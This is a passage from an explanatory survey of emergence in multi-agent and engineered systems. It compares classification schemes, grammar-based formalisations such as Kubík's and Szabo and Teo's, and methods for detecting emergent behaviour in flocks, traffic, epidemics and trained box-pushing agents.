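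Some engineers add a fourth step, "spooky" emergence. Seizovic, Thorpe and Goh, in *Cybernetics and Battle Management System (BMS) in network soldier system application*, credit the four-step version to Rainey and Tolk, who built on a taxonomy by Maier. "Spooky" usually refers to behaviour that conflicts with the known properties of the components, so that no model built from them could reproduce it. Of the four, this is closest to strong emergence in Chalmers's sense.

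Usage varies even among engineers. Holt (2024), an engineer at Boeing, calls an aircraft's designed capabilities weak emergence, whereas Adcock and colleagues call controlled flight simple emergence. *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2015) describes weak emergence as the simplest form of emergence and cites Fromm, among others, for the term, although Fromm describes a simpler type.

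A behaviour can also move along this scale as engineers learn more. Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, give the example of deadlock in a seat reservation system. One kind of process locks the payment data and then the seat data, and another locks them in the opposite order. Each runs without trouble on its own, but if they run together, each may take its first lock and then wait forever for the lock the other holds. Deadlock puzzled engineers until a full explanation appeared around 1970, and computing students now learn how to prevent it. It has moved from strong to weak on Page's scale, although the processes still interact in the same way.

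Axelsson would replace the classes with a continuum based on how much computation it takes to deduce the behaviour. He adds that engineers who lack the time or data for that computation have to treat the behaviour as strongly emergent, whatever its status in principle. This is sensible advice for a project, but it means the same behaviour can be classified differently depending on the time and data available.

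### Value: positive and negative emergence

Engineers also classify emergent behaviours by whether they are wanted. In *Practical Modeling Concepts for Engineering Emergence in Systems of Systems*, Giammarco (2018) calls them "positive" if stakeholders want them and "negative" if stakeholders want designers to suppress or exclude them.

Kopetz and colleagues combine this division with a second one, between expected and unexpected emergence. Expected benefits are the normal aim of design, while unexpected benefits are a pleasant surprise. Designers can avoid expected harm by following suitable rules, as they now do with deadlock. Unexpected harm is the main problem. Their example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. They consider the crash explainable in principle, but nobody had the record of the exact order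 of events needed to reconstruct it.

This division depends on someone's purpose rather than on how the behaviour arises, so it can separate behaviours that the other schemes group together. An animator wants boids to flock. Singh (2017), in *Detection of Emergent Behaviors in System of Dynamical Systems Using Similitude Theory*, simulated drones that were supposed to spread out over a plume and keep their information about it up to date. When the drones flocked, the information became older, so flocking was unwanted. Fromm's scheme would put both flocks in the same type.

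"Positive" and "negative" emergence are also easily confused with positive and negative feedback. Negative feedback stabilises a market price, but most people would call the result positive emergence.

### Four cases under every scheme

The table below applies the schemes to a clock, a flock of boids, a market bubble and the three robots. Fromm classifies clocks, flocks and bubbles, and Bar-Yam classifies machines and the parity rule. The other entries are inferred from the definitions.

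| Scheme | Sorts by | Clock | Flock | Market bubble | Robots with a parity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fromm | Feedback | Ia, simple | IIa, weak | IIb, weak, or IIIa, multiple | Ia or IIa, depending on how they keep to the rule |
| Bar-Yam | Constraint on the whole | Type 1, weak | Type 1, weak | Type 1 for imitation among buyers, type 2 for the matching of supply and demand | Type 2, strong |
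| Page's scale | Predictability | Simple | Weak | Strong if nobody expected it, otherwise weak | Simple |
| Positive or negative | Value to designers or users | Positive | Either | Negative for most people | Positive if the rule is useful |

The classifications differ most on the robots. On Page's scale their behaviour is simple, because the engineer who wrote the rule knows that the number of lit lamps will always be odd. For Bar-Yam it is strong, because nobody could find the rule by watching one or two robots. Both can be right, since Page's scale concerns what the designer can predict and Bar-Yam's types concern what an observer can find in the parts. Computers use the same kind of rule, in the form of parity bits, to detect errors, because a total that should be odd but is even shows that the data has been corrupted.

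In Fromm's scheme, the robots' type depends on the mechanism. If one robot has the fixed job of correcting the total, the group resembles a machine and belongs in Type Ia. If all three robots keep adjusting their lamps in response to the group's total, Type IIa fits better.

Fromm lists bubbles and crashes under Type IIb, where imitation drives the price further and further, but places real stock markets in Type IIIa, because high prices eventually deter buyers and the bubble shrinks. The bubble's type may therefore depend on whether one looks at the rise alone or at the whole cycle. Fromm's and Bar-Yam's classifications conflict more directly on ordinary market pricing: Fromm lists it as weak emergence, while Bar-Yam lists the matching of supply and demand as strong.

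A network of clocks seems harder to classify than a single clock. Kopetz and colleagues describe computers that exchange clock readings, calculate a common time and reset their clocks to match. The common time remains reliable as long as fewer than a third of the clocks are faulty, so four clocks can tolerate one bad one. The network is as carefully designed as a single clock, but the common time is used to correct each clock in it. Fromm describes Type Ia as intentional and without feedback, and Type IIa as unintentional and with feedback, so a designed system with feedback fits neither description.

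### Would two people classify the same behaviour alike?

Singh and co-authors (2017) applied Fromm's taxonomy to their simulated drone swarms. Singh's related study of drones over a plume dealt with the earlier step of detecting unwanted flocking. It combined variables such as speeds and distances into quantities without units. For example, one could divide the distance between two drones by the range of their sensors. This leaves fewer variables to monitor, so detection takes fewer resources. The study, a short paper, gives no error rate.

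In *Fuzzy Logic for Emergence Verification*, Boukehila extended Singh and co-authors' formal specification of Type II emergence and applied it to boids. Boukehila's rule classifies a behaviour as Type II if it is emergent and involves a system that sends negative feedback to a component. This leaves out the positive feedback of Type IIb, so a bubble would not qualify. The program classified each run by how often the boids carried out each of Reynolds's three rules. For example, it classified a run with a lot of aggregation and alignment but little avoidance as weak emergence.

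Boukehila reports that the program classified between 80.3% and 91.3% of cases correctly, depending on its settings. These figures measure agreement with the study's own labels. Boukehila does not mention a second person who labelled the same runs, so the figures are not evidence that independent classifiers would agree.

None of the works that propose these schemes reports a test in which two people independently classified the same cases. The closest study, *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, examined how well people recognise a swarm that is gathering, flocking or dispersing amid background noise. People can recognise these behaviours without deciding which type of emergence they are.

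Fromm uses "positive feedback" for feedback that amplifies change, as in a bubble. Boukehila, citing Fromm, uses it for orders that keep a system from drifting into harmful behaviour. Two people who understood the term in these different ways would sort many cases differently while believing they were using the same taxonomy.

A fair test would also have to tell the classifiers how the agents work, because Fromm's types depend on feedback, and agents can follow the same paths with or without it, as Vega and Nowzari's six circling agents showed. An automated classifier that sorts boids reliably might also fail on drones. Jesus and Kuckling (2026), in *How Swarms Differ*, note that researchers often choose numerical features to suit one swarm behaviour, usually without considering whether they work for others.

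## Can we compute what the whole can do and its parts cannot?

The grammar-based approach turns a common description of emergence, that the whole is more than the sum of its parts, into a calculation. It lists every state that a group of agents can reach, then removes those that could also be obtained by adding up the agents' separate behaviours. The remaining states count as emergent. Unlike methods that track a chosen variable or type of event, this approach does not need a description of the emergent behaviour in advance.

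### Words, grammars and languages

The approach borrows from formal language theory, which Noam Chomsky put into its modern form to study human language. According to *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, researchers have since applied it to programming languages, RNA molecules and the songs of chickadees. The basic terms are:

- An **alphabet** is a finite set of symbols.
- A **word** is a string of symbols from the alphabet.
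- A **language** is a set of words, which can be finite or infinite.
- A **grammar** is a starting point plus a set of rules for rewriting symbols. It generates the language of all the words that the rules can produce from that start.

Grammars that work on the same word can produce more together than alone. Freund, Kelemen and Păun (2003) give an example with two grammars in *A Note on Emergence in Multi-Agent String Processing Systems*. Grammar 1 can only replace A with aB, and grammar 2 can only replace B with Ab or b. Working alone, grammar 1 starts from A and grammar 2 from B, and each stops after one replacement because none of its rules apply to the result. Separately, they produce only three words, aB, Ab and b. If they share a word that starts as A, they can go from A to aB, aAb, aaBb and aabb. Their joint language is infinite because they can produce one or more a's followed by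 the same number of b's.

In a multi-agent system, each agent is a grammar. The shared word describes the environment and all the agents in it, and each agent acts by rewriting part of that word. A word therefore represents one state of the system, and the language is the set of states the system can reach, with no record of their order.

### Two agents on three cells

Take a row of three cells. A moving agent starts in the left-hand cell, facing east, and a parked agent sits in the right-hand cell. The alphabet has four symbols: E for the mover facing east, W for the mover facing west, P for the parked agent and 0 for an empty cell. The starting word is E0P, and the mover has three rules:

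- E0 becomes 0E (move east into an empty cell).
- EP becomes WP (turn round if the parked agent is in the way).
- 0W becomes W0 (move west into an empty cell).

The parked agent has no rules. If no rule applies, nothing changes. Together, the agents produce E0P, 0EP, 0WP and W0P.

We first run each agent alone to find the sum of their separate behaviours. The mover produces E00, 0E0 and 00E, then stays at the east end. It never turns round because it never meets another agent. The parked agent produces only 00P.

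We then combine these words by **superimposition**, which lays one word over another, cell by cell. An agent's symbol covers an empty cell, so E00 and 00P combine to make E0P. If two agents are in the same cell, the one on top hides the other. The calculation includes both orders, so combining 00E and 00P gives both 00E and 00P.

| Language | Words |
|---|---|
| Mover alone | E00, 0E0, 00E |
| Parked agent alone | 00P |
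| Sum (superimposed) | E0P, 0EP, 00E, 00P |
| Whole (interacting) | E0P, 0EP, 0WP, W0P |
| Whole minus sum | 0WP, W0P |

The two emergent states are those in which the mover faces west. Interaction also rules out two states, 00E and 00P, in which both agents would be in the same cell, but the subtraction does not account for these.

### From Kubík to Szabo and Teo

Kubík (2003), in *Toward a Formalization of Emergence*, proposed this subtraction as a definition of "basic emergence". A property is emergent in this sense if agents can produce it by interacting with one another and the environment, but summing their individual behaviours in that environment cannot. In symbols:

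emergent states = L(whole) − L(sum)

L(whole) is the language of the interacting agents, and L(sum) is the superimposition of their separate languages. *Goals as Emergent Autopoietic Processes* interprets L(sum) as the conditions the agents could bring about individually. Kubík's example was a small Game of Life in which each cell is an agent that cannot move. Luong (2014) writes in *Grammar-Based Set-Theoretic Formalization of Emergence in Complex Systems* that Kubík chose superimposition for lack of a better way to add up behaviours.

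Claudia Szabo and Yong Meng Teo extended the definition in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*. Their version allows several types of agent, each with its own attributes and rules. Agents can enter or leave the system while it runs, and they can move, because position and velocity can be attributes. Szabo and Teo also distinguish emergent states from emergent properties. A property such as flocking may develop over many states, and an expert still has to pick out the states that belong to it.

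### Ducks and geese

Szabo and Teo tested the method on a version of Reynolds's boids with five ducks and five geese on an 8 by 8 grid. Ducks fly up to two cells per step and geese up to three. Every bird avoids all the others, but aligns and aggregates only with its own kind. A bird's symbol records its type, position and velocity. A bird on its own never changes velocity.

To find L(whole), the program runs the simulation until a state recurs, after which everything repeats. In one run, the birds settled into a fixed formation at step 4 and repeated an earlier state at step 12, so steps 0 to 11 gave 12 distinct states. Only the starting state was also in L(sum), so the other 11 were emergent. Szabo and Teo counted the birds as flocking if at least five of one type flew together, each next to another of its type. Ten of the 11 emergent states met this criterion.

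The number of emergent states that count as flocking can depend heavily on how a flock is defined. In Luong's run on a 16 by 16 grid, 46 of 47 states were emergent. Of those 46, 43 show flocking if a flock needs at least three birds of one type, 24 if it needs four, and 17 if it needs five. The method can find emergent states without a description of flocking, but it needs one to identify which of them show flocking.

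The table below gives averages over ten runs with random starting positions and velocities. The running times come from Luong.

| Birds | States in L(whole) | States in L(sum) | Emergent states | Emergent share of L(whole) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 767 | 6 | 46% | 0.3 seconds |
| 6 | 18 | 70,118 | 12 | 67% | 3.7 seconds |
| 8 | 13 | 509,103 | 9 | 69% | 7.4 minutes |
| 10 | 26 | 13,314,066 | 23 | 88% | 52 minutes |

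### The cost of listing the sum

Computing L(sum) takes most of the running time. A lone bird flies in a straight line, and because opposite edges of the grid join up, it returns to its starting point within eight steps and so has at most eight states. But L(sum) combines every state of each bird with every state of all the others, so ten birds can have up to 8¹⁰ combinations (about a billion), even before the program considers which bird is on top.

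Szabo and Teo also give worst-case formulas. If *n* agents can move anywhere on *c* cells and each has *s* possible states in each cell, L(sum) can contain up to *c*ⁿ × *s*ⁿ states. L(whole) is smaller because agents cannot share a cell, so the first factor is only the number of ways to choose *n* cells out of *c*. For ten birds on 64 cells, that factor is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ for L(whole) and 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for L(sum).

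One reduction they propose is to exclude impossible combinations, such as two cars swapping places on a single-lane road, from L(sum). They left the method to future work. Excluding these combinations would save time and memory but would not change the result, since impossible combinations never appear in L(whole).

The program could have tested this flock without listing L(sum). For each observed state, it could have checked whether the birds could be paired with the original ones so that each had a position and velocity its partner would have reached alone. This takes little computation for 26 states of ten birds. It would be harder for agents that leave marks in the environment, as ants do, because the marks can overwrite one another.

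Szabo and Teo replaced L(sum) with a "degree of interaction". They rescaled each attribute to run from 0 to 1, estimated how much each bird's neighbours had changed it since the start, and averaged over all the birds. A state counted as emergent if this average was above a threshold, which they set at 0.1. In the experiments they used only the birds' positions. This let them simulate 1,024 birds on a 128 by 128 grid in about nine hours. Of the 4,072 states, 4,060 were emergent.

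The results depend heavily on the threshold. In a run with 64 birds on a 16 by 16 grid, 186 of the 220 states had a degree of at least 0.3, but only three reached 0.4. Szabo and Teo suggest that the birds' rules may produce a characteristic distribution of degrees.

The high scores may instead show little more than that the birds have moved. The measure should exclude any change that a bird would have made alone, but the published pseudocode adds up each bird's total change. Two cells picked at random on a 16 by 16 grid are, on average, about 0.35 of the grid's width apart along each axis, so birds that had wandered until their positions were unrelated to where they started would also score about 0.35.

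### Does every effect of interaction count?

In the three-cell example, one agent simply blocks another, which then turns round, and it is hard to see this as emergence in any interesting sense. The flock has the same problem. A lone bird never changes velocity, so a state usually counts as emergent as soon as one bird has swerved to avoid another and not yet returned to its old course. Birds that dodged one another without ever forming a flock could have just as high a share of emergent states. Szabo and Teo did not simulate such birds for comparison, so the figure of 88% for ten birds is not evidence of flocking.

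Luong also applied the degree of interaction to computer programs. The programs' threads, which are parts that run side by side, competed for two shared resources and could deadlock like the processes in the seat reservation system. With two threads, the program could reach 13 states, six of which counted as emergent. One was the deadlock, and another was the state in which both threads had finished, which they can reach only by running one after the other. With 12 threads, 90,075 of the 90,112 reachable states were emergent, including 36,864 deadlocks. The method is useful because it found every deadlock without a description of what to look for, but with 12 threads it classified almost every reachable state as emergent.

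Szabo and Teo present their method as a test for weak emergence, but it does not test for it in Bedau's sense. By Bedau's standard, nothing in Spreading Life is weakly emergent, even when a single living cell grows into an ever larger square. But if each cell is an agent, Szabo and Teo's method counts every state after the first as emergent. A dead cell with no neighbours never comes alive, so these states are in L(whole) but not in L(sum).

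The subtraction can also miss behaviour that is emergent by other criteria. Langton's ant passed the surprise test, but it is a single agent, so its behaviour alone is the behaviour of the whole system. Subtracting one from the other leaves nothing, and by this test the ant's highway is not emergent.

The subtraction also cannot detect interactions that only rule states out. Suppose each of Bar-Yam's three robots, left alone, switches its lamp on and off. L(sum) then contains all eight combinations of lamps, including the four that the parity rule allows. Subtracting L(sum) from those four leaves nothing, so the subtraction misses a rule that Bar-Yam calls strongly emergent. It also misses deadlock if each thread's symbol records its progress. Each thread can take its first resource when running alone, so L(sum) already contains the combination in which both have done so. Luong's version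 detected the deadlock only because it used the degree of interaction instead.

Freund and colleagues use a much stricter test. Their "sum" includes every language that can be built from the agents' languages with certain standard operations, such as substituting symbols, merging languages and stringing words together. These operations can build any "regular" language, meaning one that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. The language with equal numbers of a's and b's is not regular, because recognising it requires a count that can grow without limit. The two grammars therefore still show emergence. Freund and colleagues also measure the degree of emergence by counting how many levels the group's language is above its members' languages in a standard hierarchy.

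This test rules out trivial effects such as the turning agent, but it also rules out Szabo and Teo's flock. A fixed number of birds on a finite grid can reach only finitely many states, and any finite language is regular, so by this test the flock has no emergence, whatever the birds do. The test is more useful for comparing kinds of rule system than for examining a particular simulation.

### What the choice of symbols decides

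Luong argues that emergence should be a feature of the system and not depend on the observer, and *Emergence in entity grammar systems* has a similar aim. The grammar-based approach partly achieves this, because people who disagree about how many birds make a flock will still get the same set of emergent states from the same model. But somebody has to choose the alphabet first, and that choice can determine the result.

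In the three-cell example, the emergent states are new only in that the mover faces west. If its symbol recorded only its position, the whole language would shrink to two words, one with the mover in the left-hand cell and one with it next to the parked agent. Both words are in the sum, so nothing would be emergent, even though the agents would behave as before.

The result also depends on whether the symbols identify individual agents. Suppose two agents start at opposite ends of a row of four cells, facing each other, and turn round when they meet. The words are E00W, 0EW0, 0WE0 and W00E. All four are in the sum, because two agents that passed through each other would produce the same words. If each agent has its own pair of symbols, the last two words become emergent, because neither agent ever turns round alone. Szabo and Teo's symbols record a bird's type but not which bird it is, so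 their method would not detect two ducks swapping courses in this way.

Whether a system has emergent states can also depend on what the modeller treats as an agent. Langton's ant has none if the ant is the only agent, but it might have some if the modeller also treated the cells as agents.

Luong acknowledges that the results depend on the model, and that a designer may leave out the rules that produce emergence. Luong studied threads partly for this reason, since a program is already a complete specification and does not have to be simplified into a model. But Luong's symbols covered only the steps that affected the shared resources, so the analysis would have missed any interaction through another route, such as competition for processor time.

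## How is emergence detected in a running system or its records?

The grammar-based approach needs a model in which each agent can also run alone, which someone watching real traffic or reading the log of a finished simulation may not have. Other methods use whatever information is available, such as a record of which rules the agents followed, a macro variable, the agents' paths or the networks that control them. Some methods work while the system is running and others only afterwards. Szabo, Teo and Chengleput (2014), in *Understanding Complex Systems*, describe these as live and post-mortem analysis.

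### Searching a log for a known pattern

Chih-Chun Chen, Sylvia Nagl and Christopher Clack specify emergent behaviours as "complex events", which are patterns of lower-level events. In *A theoretical framework for conducting multi-level studies of complex social systems* (2013), a simple event is a change of state that results from executing one rule once, and a complex event combines several simple events. These component events can have positions in time, physical space or any other dimension, according to the survey *Multi-level agent-based modeling* (2012), so the pattern can specify when and where each one happens.

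An analyst might look for turns that spread through a flock. The pattern could start with one boid swerving under the avoidance rule. A neighbour then turns the same way under the alignment rule, then one of that boid's neighbours does, and so on until at least five boids have turned. A program searches the log for every sequence that fits. Five boids that all swerved to avoid the same pillar would not match, even if they moved in much the same way, because they all turned under the avoidance rule.

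The output is a list of occurrences, each with the rule executions that make it up, so the analyst can trace the group's behaviour back to what individual agents did. But someone has to write the pattern first, which *A theoretical framework* acknowledges is often impractical, because the relationships between events may be unknown and the simulation's purpose may be to discover them. It suggests using a threshold on a macro variable instead. For example, an analyst could select the runs in which the average crime rate changed by more than a set amount, then examine the events in those runs to help explain the change.

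Variable-based methods start from a macro variable. They are easy to run, but an expert has to choose the variable. Singh used one to detect drones flocking when they should have spread out. Szabo and Teo also developed a method that works back from the chosen variables to the interactions behind a flock, a glider or a traffic jam. Szabo and colleagues say the method's accuracy depends heavily on which variables are chosen.

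### Counting interactions

Chan (2011) proposed a measure of emergence that needs no description of the behaviour. Each agent has a counter that goes up when it interacts directly with another agent. Chan treats a departure from the normal count as emergence, but someone still has to decide what count is normal.

Szabo and colleagues adapted this measure to boids. At each step, they counted the birds that had followed at least one rule involving neighbours. After the run, they rescaled the counts so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. If one, three and five birds interacted at the successive steps of a three-step run, the scores would be 0, 0.5 and 1.

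Szabo and colleagues classify the highest-scoring state as emergent, so their method finds emergence in almost any run. If a single bird in a scattered crowd reacted to a neighbour once, that step would score 1. The counter may also count the wrong behaviour. They say, when discussing running times, that it goes up whenever the separation rule is called, but they note elsewhere that separation discourages flocking.

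Their second measure adds up each bird's distance to its nearest neighbour and gives tightly packed states a high score. The two measures roughly agreed for 64 birds, where 36 of 249 states scored at least 0.8 by distance and 49 did by counting. They diverged for 4,096 birds, where 442 of 4,868 states (9%) scored at least 0.8 by distance and 2,583 (53%) did by counting. Szabo and colleagues left it to future work to measure what share of the high-scoring states are truly emergent and what share of the emergent states score highly.

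### Comparing a system with a known flock

Szabo and colleagues also tested a method that compares a run with a known example of the behaviour. For each stretch of the run, a program builds a graph with a point for every bird and a link between birds that interacted, weighted by how often they interacted. It then measures the distance between this graph and the graph of a known flock, and classifies the birds as flocking if the distance is below a threshold.

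The program compares the two graphs using the Hausdorff distance. It finds the gap between each point in the first graph and the nearest point in the second, and keeps the largest gap. It then does the same in the other direction and takes the larger of the two results. Suppose three birds are at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the reference birds are at 0, 1 and 5. The largest gap is 1 in the first direction and 3 in the second, so the distance is 3. One distant bird can therefore determine the result. Since the Hausdorff distance doesn't measure how often birds interact, the program moves each bird towards those it interacted with most before calculating the distance.

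The method used a flock of 20 birds as its reference and detected flocking in groups of 16 birds and of 50 to 100. It also worked when one model had a single type of bird and the other had two. Szabo and colleagues do not report how often it wrongly identified other groups as flocks, and they had not yet tested it across domains, for example by comparing flocks with traffic jams.

### Detection as part of the simulation

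Foguelman, Henning and colleagues (2020), in *EB-DEVS*, build detection into the simulation itself. They extend DEVS, a general formalism for simulating systems as sequences of events. In ordinary DEVS, a group of agents has no state of its own. EB-DEVS adds one:

1. When an agent's state changes, it can send a message to the group model.
2. The group model uses these messages to update a macro state.
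3. The agents can read the macro state and take it into account when they next change.

One example is an epidemic among 500 agents, a tenth of them infected at the start. The group model tracked how fast the number of infected agents grew. When growth passed a threshold, it registered an "outbreak", and any uninfected agent that then encountered the infection became vaccinated instead of falling ill. Over 50 runs, there were fewer infected agents than in the same model without vaccination.

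Foguelman and colleagues also simulated 200 boids and included the number of separate flocks in the macro state. Ordinary boids merged into fewer, larger flocks. In another version, the boids steered away from their neighbours whenever there were too many flocks, and they never settled.

Foguelman and colleagues argue that a modeller should not explicitly encode an emergent property, because it would then be neither surprising nor truly emergent. Their epidemic model meets this requirement in the sense that no agent's rules directly produce an outbreak. The modeller still decided in advance what an outbreak is and how much growth it takes. EB-DEVS can detect a behaviour as soon as it appears, but only if the modeller has already thought of it.

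### Detection by the agents themselves

In real traffic, there may be no central monitor with access to every car. In *Decentralised Detection of Emergence in Complex Adaptive Systems*, O'Toole, Nallur and Clarke (2017) therefore have the agents do the detecting. Their algorithm, DETect, relies on the effect that an emergent behaviour has on the agents. On an open road, for example, a car's speed has little to do with the distance to the next car, but in a jam the two are closely linked. The algorithm has four steps:

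1. Each agent uses statistical methods to select which properties of itself and its surroundings to monitor.
2. It tracks the relationship between these properties over time.
3. If the relationship changes significantly, the agent communicates with others to establish whether enough of them have experienced a similar change at the same time.
4. If they have, the agents report an emergent event.

DETect can detect emergent behaviour, such as a traffic jam, without a description of it in advance. In a thesis, O'Toole (2016) tested it on simulated flocks, traffic, and pedestrians walking in opposite directions. It detected when the emergent behaviour formed in all three, but detected when it ended only for the pedestrians and the traffic.

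DETect could also raise false alarms when something outside the system affects many agents at once. If heavy rain made every driver slow down and leave more space, the relationship between speed and distance might change for all of them even if there were no jam.

Chen, Du and Wang (2024), in *A Hierarchical Framework with Spatio-Temporal Consistency Learning for Emergence Detection*, identify two other weaknesses in DETect. It counts the agents that report a change but ignores their locations, although a hundred reports from one district may mean something different from a hundred scattered across a city. It also uses linear regression, which can miss nonlinear relationships.

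In their alternative, a neural network summarises the recent movements of each agent and its neighbours. Each agent's score rises when its summary changes, and the agent combines this score with its neighbours' scores. Regional monitors add up the scores in their areas, and a global monitor checks for changes in the pattern across regions. The networks learn from recorded runs without anyone marking where emergence begins or ends.

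Chen, Du and Wang tested the method on simulations of 150 birds, 382 pedestrians and 2,522 cars. They determined when emergence began or ended from a macro variable for each system: the number of map squares without birds, the number of lanes the pedestrians formed, and the number of congested road segments. A separate program used data from the whole run to find abrupt changes in each variable, and the researchers checked the results by hand. A detection close enough to one of these changes counted as a hit, and any other as a false alarm.

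Hits and false alarms should be counted separately because changes are rare. A run of the bird simulation had 1,000 time points at which a change could be recorded and only about ten actual changes. A detector that never reported a change would be right about 99% of the time. One that gave a false alarm at 5% of the other points would produce about 50 false alarms for every ten real changes.

The new method was more accurate than DETect and than other deep-learning methods on all three simulations. But the test covered only behaviours that people already knew how to measure, so it provides only some indirect evidence that the method would notice an unfamiliar one.

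### Telling order from disorder in recorded paths

Sometimes the only record is of where the agents went. Faruque and Ahmed (2024), in *Singular knee identification to support emergence recognition*, test whether such a record can be compressed. For example, a recording of ten boids flying in a plane contains 20 coordinates per frame. If the boids fly in a rigid formation, all 20 change in step with the two coordinates of the formation's centre. The positions of ten boids that jump about at random can't be compressed this way.

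The method has three steps:

1. Put the record in a table with two rows for each agent, one for each coordinate, and a column for each moment. Rescale the rows so that they all have the same average and spread.
2. Break the table down into independent patterns of movement, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Each pattern has a singular value, which is larger the more of the movement it accounts for.
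3. Plot these values from largest to smallest and measure the angle at the curve's sharpest bend, or "knee".

In an orderly group, a few patterns account for most of the movement, so the curve drops steeply and then flattens out. In random noise, all the patterns matter about equally, so the curve is nearly straight. In 275 simulations of 50 agents each, the curve's angle was about 180 degrees for pure noise, 150 when noise affected the agents' velocities, and 120 when it affected their accelerations. The angle was lower still for more ordered groups, including standard models of flocking.

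Faruque and Ahmed also filmed real birds with a handheld phone and tracked 18 of them for 41 frames. The angle for these birds fell between those for the simulations with velocity noise and acceleration noise. The agents in both simulations moved independently, but their paths can be compressed because each position depends on the one before. The agents in one of the more ordered simulations also did not interact and spiralled inwards according to a fixed formula, so a low angle is evidence of order but not of emergence.

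Shuffling the frames in a film of a flock would not change the result. The angle depends on the number of agents and the length of the recording, so only recordings that are similar in both are comparable. Faruque and Ahmed do not set a fixed threshold or report error rates.

Sharma and co-authors used heat maps to sort behaviours rather than score them. According to Chen and colleagues, Sharma's team extracted the main features of each map, reduced these to a few dimensions and then clustered the maps. An unfamiliar behaviour could show up as a new cluster without anyone having described it first. Someone would still have to look at the maps to say what the agents were doing and whether it was emergent.

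### Changing the concepts that agents act on

Researchers can also find evidence in trained agents by examining and altering the networks that choose their actions. Grupen and co-authors (2022) studied agents that cook together in a simulation and designed them to act on concepts that people can understand, which might include whether a teammate is carrying a plate. An experimenter can change the value of a concept and see whether the agent acts differently. If it never does, the agent is not using that concept to coordinate.

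Chen and colleagues report using this technique to see how the agents worked together and to identify "lazy" agents, whose actions did not contribute to the team's reward. It requires access to the agents' networks and a list of concepts chosen before training, so coordination that relied on a concept missing from the list would be hard to find.

### Three agents and a box

In their box-pushing experiment, Chen and colleagues looked for hierarchy without choosing any concepts. The agents had to push a round box to a target. Agent 1 started directly below the box, Agent 2 below and to the right, and Agent 3 below and to the left. In two of the three layouts, the box, which was 0.15 units wide, had to pass through a 0.2-unit gap between two obstacles.

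The agents learned by trial and error over 20,000 attempts of up to 50 steps each. They earned rewards for pushing the box, moving it closer to the target and getting it there, and lost points for collisions and for leaving the area. The rewards did not assign roles. After training, each agent chose its moves from its own observations, which included the positions and velocities of the other two agents.

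Chen and colleagues used gradients to measure how sensitive each agent's action was to another agent's state, and combined them into a "dependency value" for each agent:

Dᵢ = Σⱼ (|∇ⱼᵢ| − |∇ᵢⱼ|)

Here |∇ⱼᵢ| is the sensitivity of agent *j*'s action to agent *i*'s state, and the sum runs over the other agents. The value is high if the others are sensitive to agent *i* but agent *i* is not very sensitive to them. Take these invented figures:

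| | State of Agent 1 | State of Agent 2 | State of Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's action | – | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2's action | 0.6 | – | 0.1 |
| Agent 3's action | 0.5 | 0.3 | – |

An agent's dependency value is its column total minus its row total. For Agent 1, this is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. The values for Agents 2 and 3 are −0.2 and −0.6, so Agent 1 is the leader. The three values always add up to zero.

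In the runs that Chen and colleagues describe in most detail, the leader changed with the phase of the task:

| Task | First push | Getting past the obstacles | Final push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two obstacles, target at top left | Agent 1 (steps 0–11) | Agent 2 (12–37) | Agent 1 (38–49) |
| Two obstacles, target at top right | Agent 1 (0–12) | Agent 3 (13–28) | Agent 1 (29–49) |
| One obstacle, passed on the left | Agent 1 | Agent 3 | Agent 1 |
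| One obstacle, passed on the right | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 |

This pattern appeared in only some teams. Chen and colleagues trained six teams for each layout, each from a different random starting point. With the target at top left, the leader changed in three of the six teams, and Agent 1 led throughout in the other three. Both outcomes also occurred in the other two layouts.

Chen and colleagues attribute the changes of leader partly to position. Agent 1 starts nearest the box, which fits its lead in the first push. Position explains little about the turns, because it could be used to account for a lead by the agent on either side. With two obstacles, the agent on the right led when the box turned left. With one obstacle, the agent on the left led when the box passed on the left, and they say its position gave it an advantage in moving left.

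They also describe hierarchy as the product of "talent", meaning an agent's initial advantages, and "effort", meaning what it learns. Their example of effort is Agent 2's rise from the lowest dependency value to the highest within a single run. But the agents had finished training before that run and were no longer learning. Agent 2's dependency value rose because the positions of the agents and the box had changed.

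The test for hierarchy is also very easy to pass, because it counts any difference between two agents' dependency values as a hierarchy, and exact ties are very unlikely. Even an untrained team would almost certainly pass. Such a team could have served as a null model, a baseline without the suspected effect, but Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison. Their stronger evidence is that the leader changed at similar points in the task in different layouts.

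### Does a gradient show influence or only sensitivity?

Chen and colleagues treat a large gradient as evidence that one agent influences another's decisions. Strictly, it shows only that the second agent's network is sensitive to small changes in the first agent's state at that moment, if everything else stays the same. Sensitivity and influence can differ in several ways:

- **The action may not change.** The agents choose between five options: moving in one of four directions or staying still. If an agent's network favours "up" over "left" by 0.6 to 0.4, a shift to 0.55 and 0.45 still sends it up.
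- **A small change may miss a large effect.** An agent might stop whenever a teammate comes within 0.1 units. When the teammate is 0.3 units away, the gradient could be zero, even though moving the teammate closer would stop the agent.
- **Influence can pass through the box.** If Agent 2 pushes the box and Agent 1 responds to the box's new position, Agent 2 has influenced Agent 1. The gradient with respect to Agent 2's own state leaves this out.
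- **An obstacle can look like a leader.** Collisions cost points, so agents may be highly sensitive to a teammate that is simply in their way.

Another problem is that the dependency value is a difference, so it is zero both when two agents respond strongly and equally to each other and when they ignore each other.

The gradients are therefore good evidence of what each network responds to, but weak evidence of which agent leads. A more direct test would hold Agent 2 still, or move it, while the box is in the gap, and measure how the other agents and the box respond. If disturbing Agent 2 had a greater effect than disturbing Agent 3, and the reverse were true when the box turned the other way, the case for shifting leadership would be much stronger. Grupen and co-authors' method is closer to this because it involves changing something and observing the result.

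### Finding a behaviour nobody described

The table below compares what each method needs and produces.

| Method | Input | What people must supply | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex events | Log of rules and state changes | The pattern, or a macro variable and threshold | Each occurrence and the events behind it |
| Interaction counts | Record of interactions | A normal level or cut-off | States with unusual interaction |
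| Comparison with a known flock | Positions and interactions | A known example and a threshold | Stretches that resemble the example |
| EB-DEVS | Messages from simulated agents | The macro state and any threshold | An alert that agents can act on |
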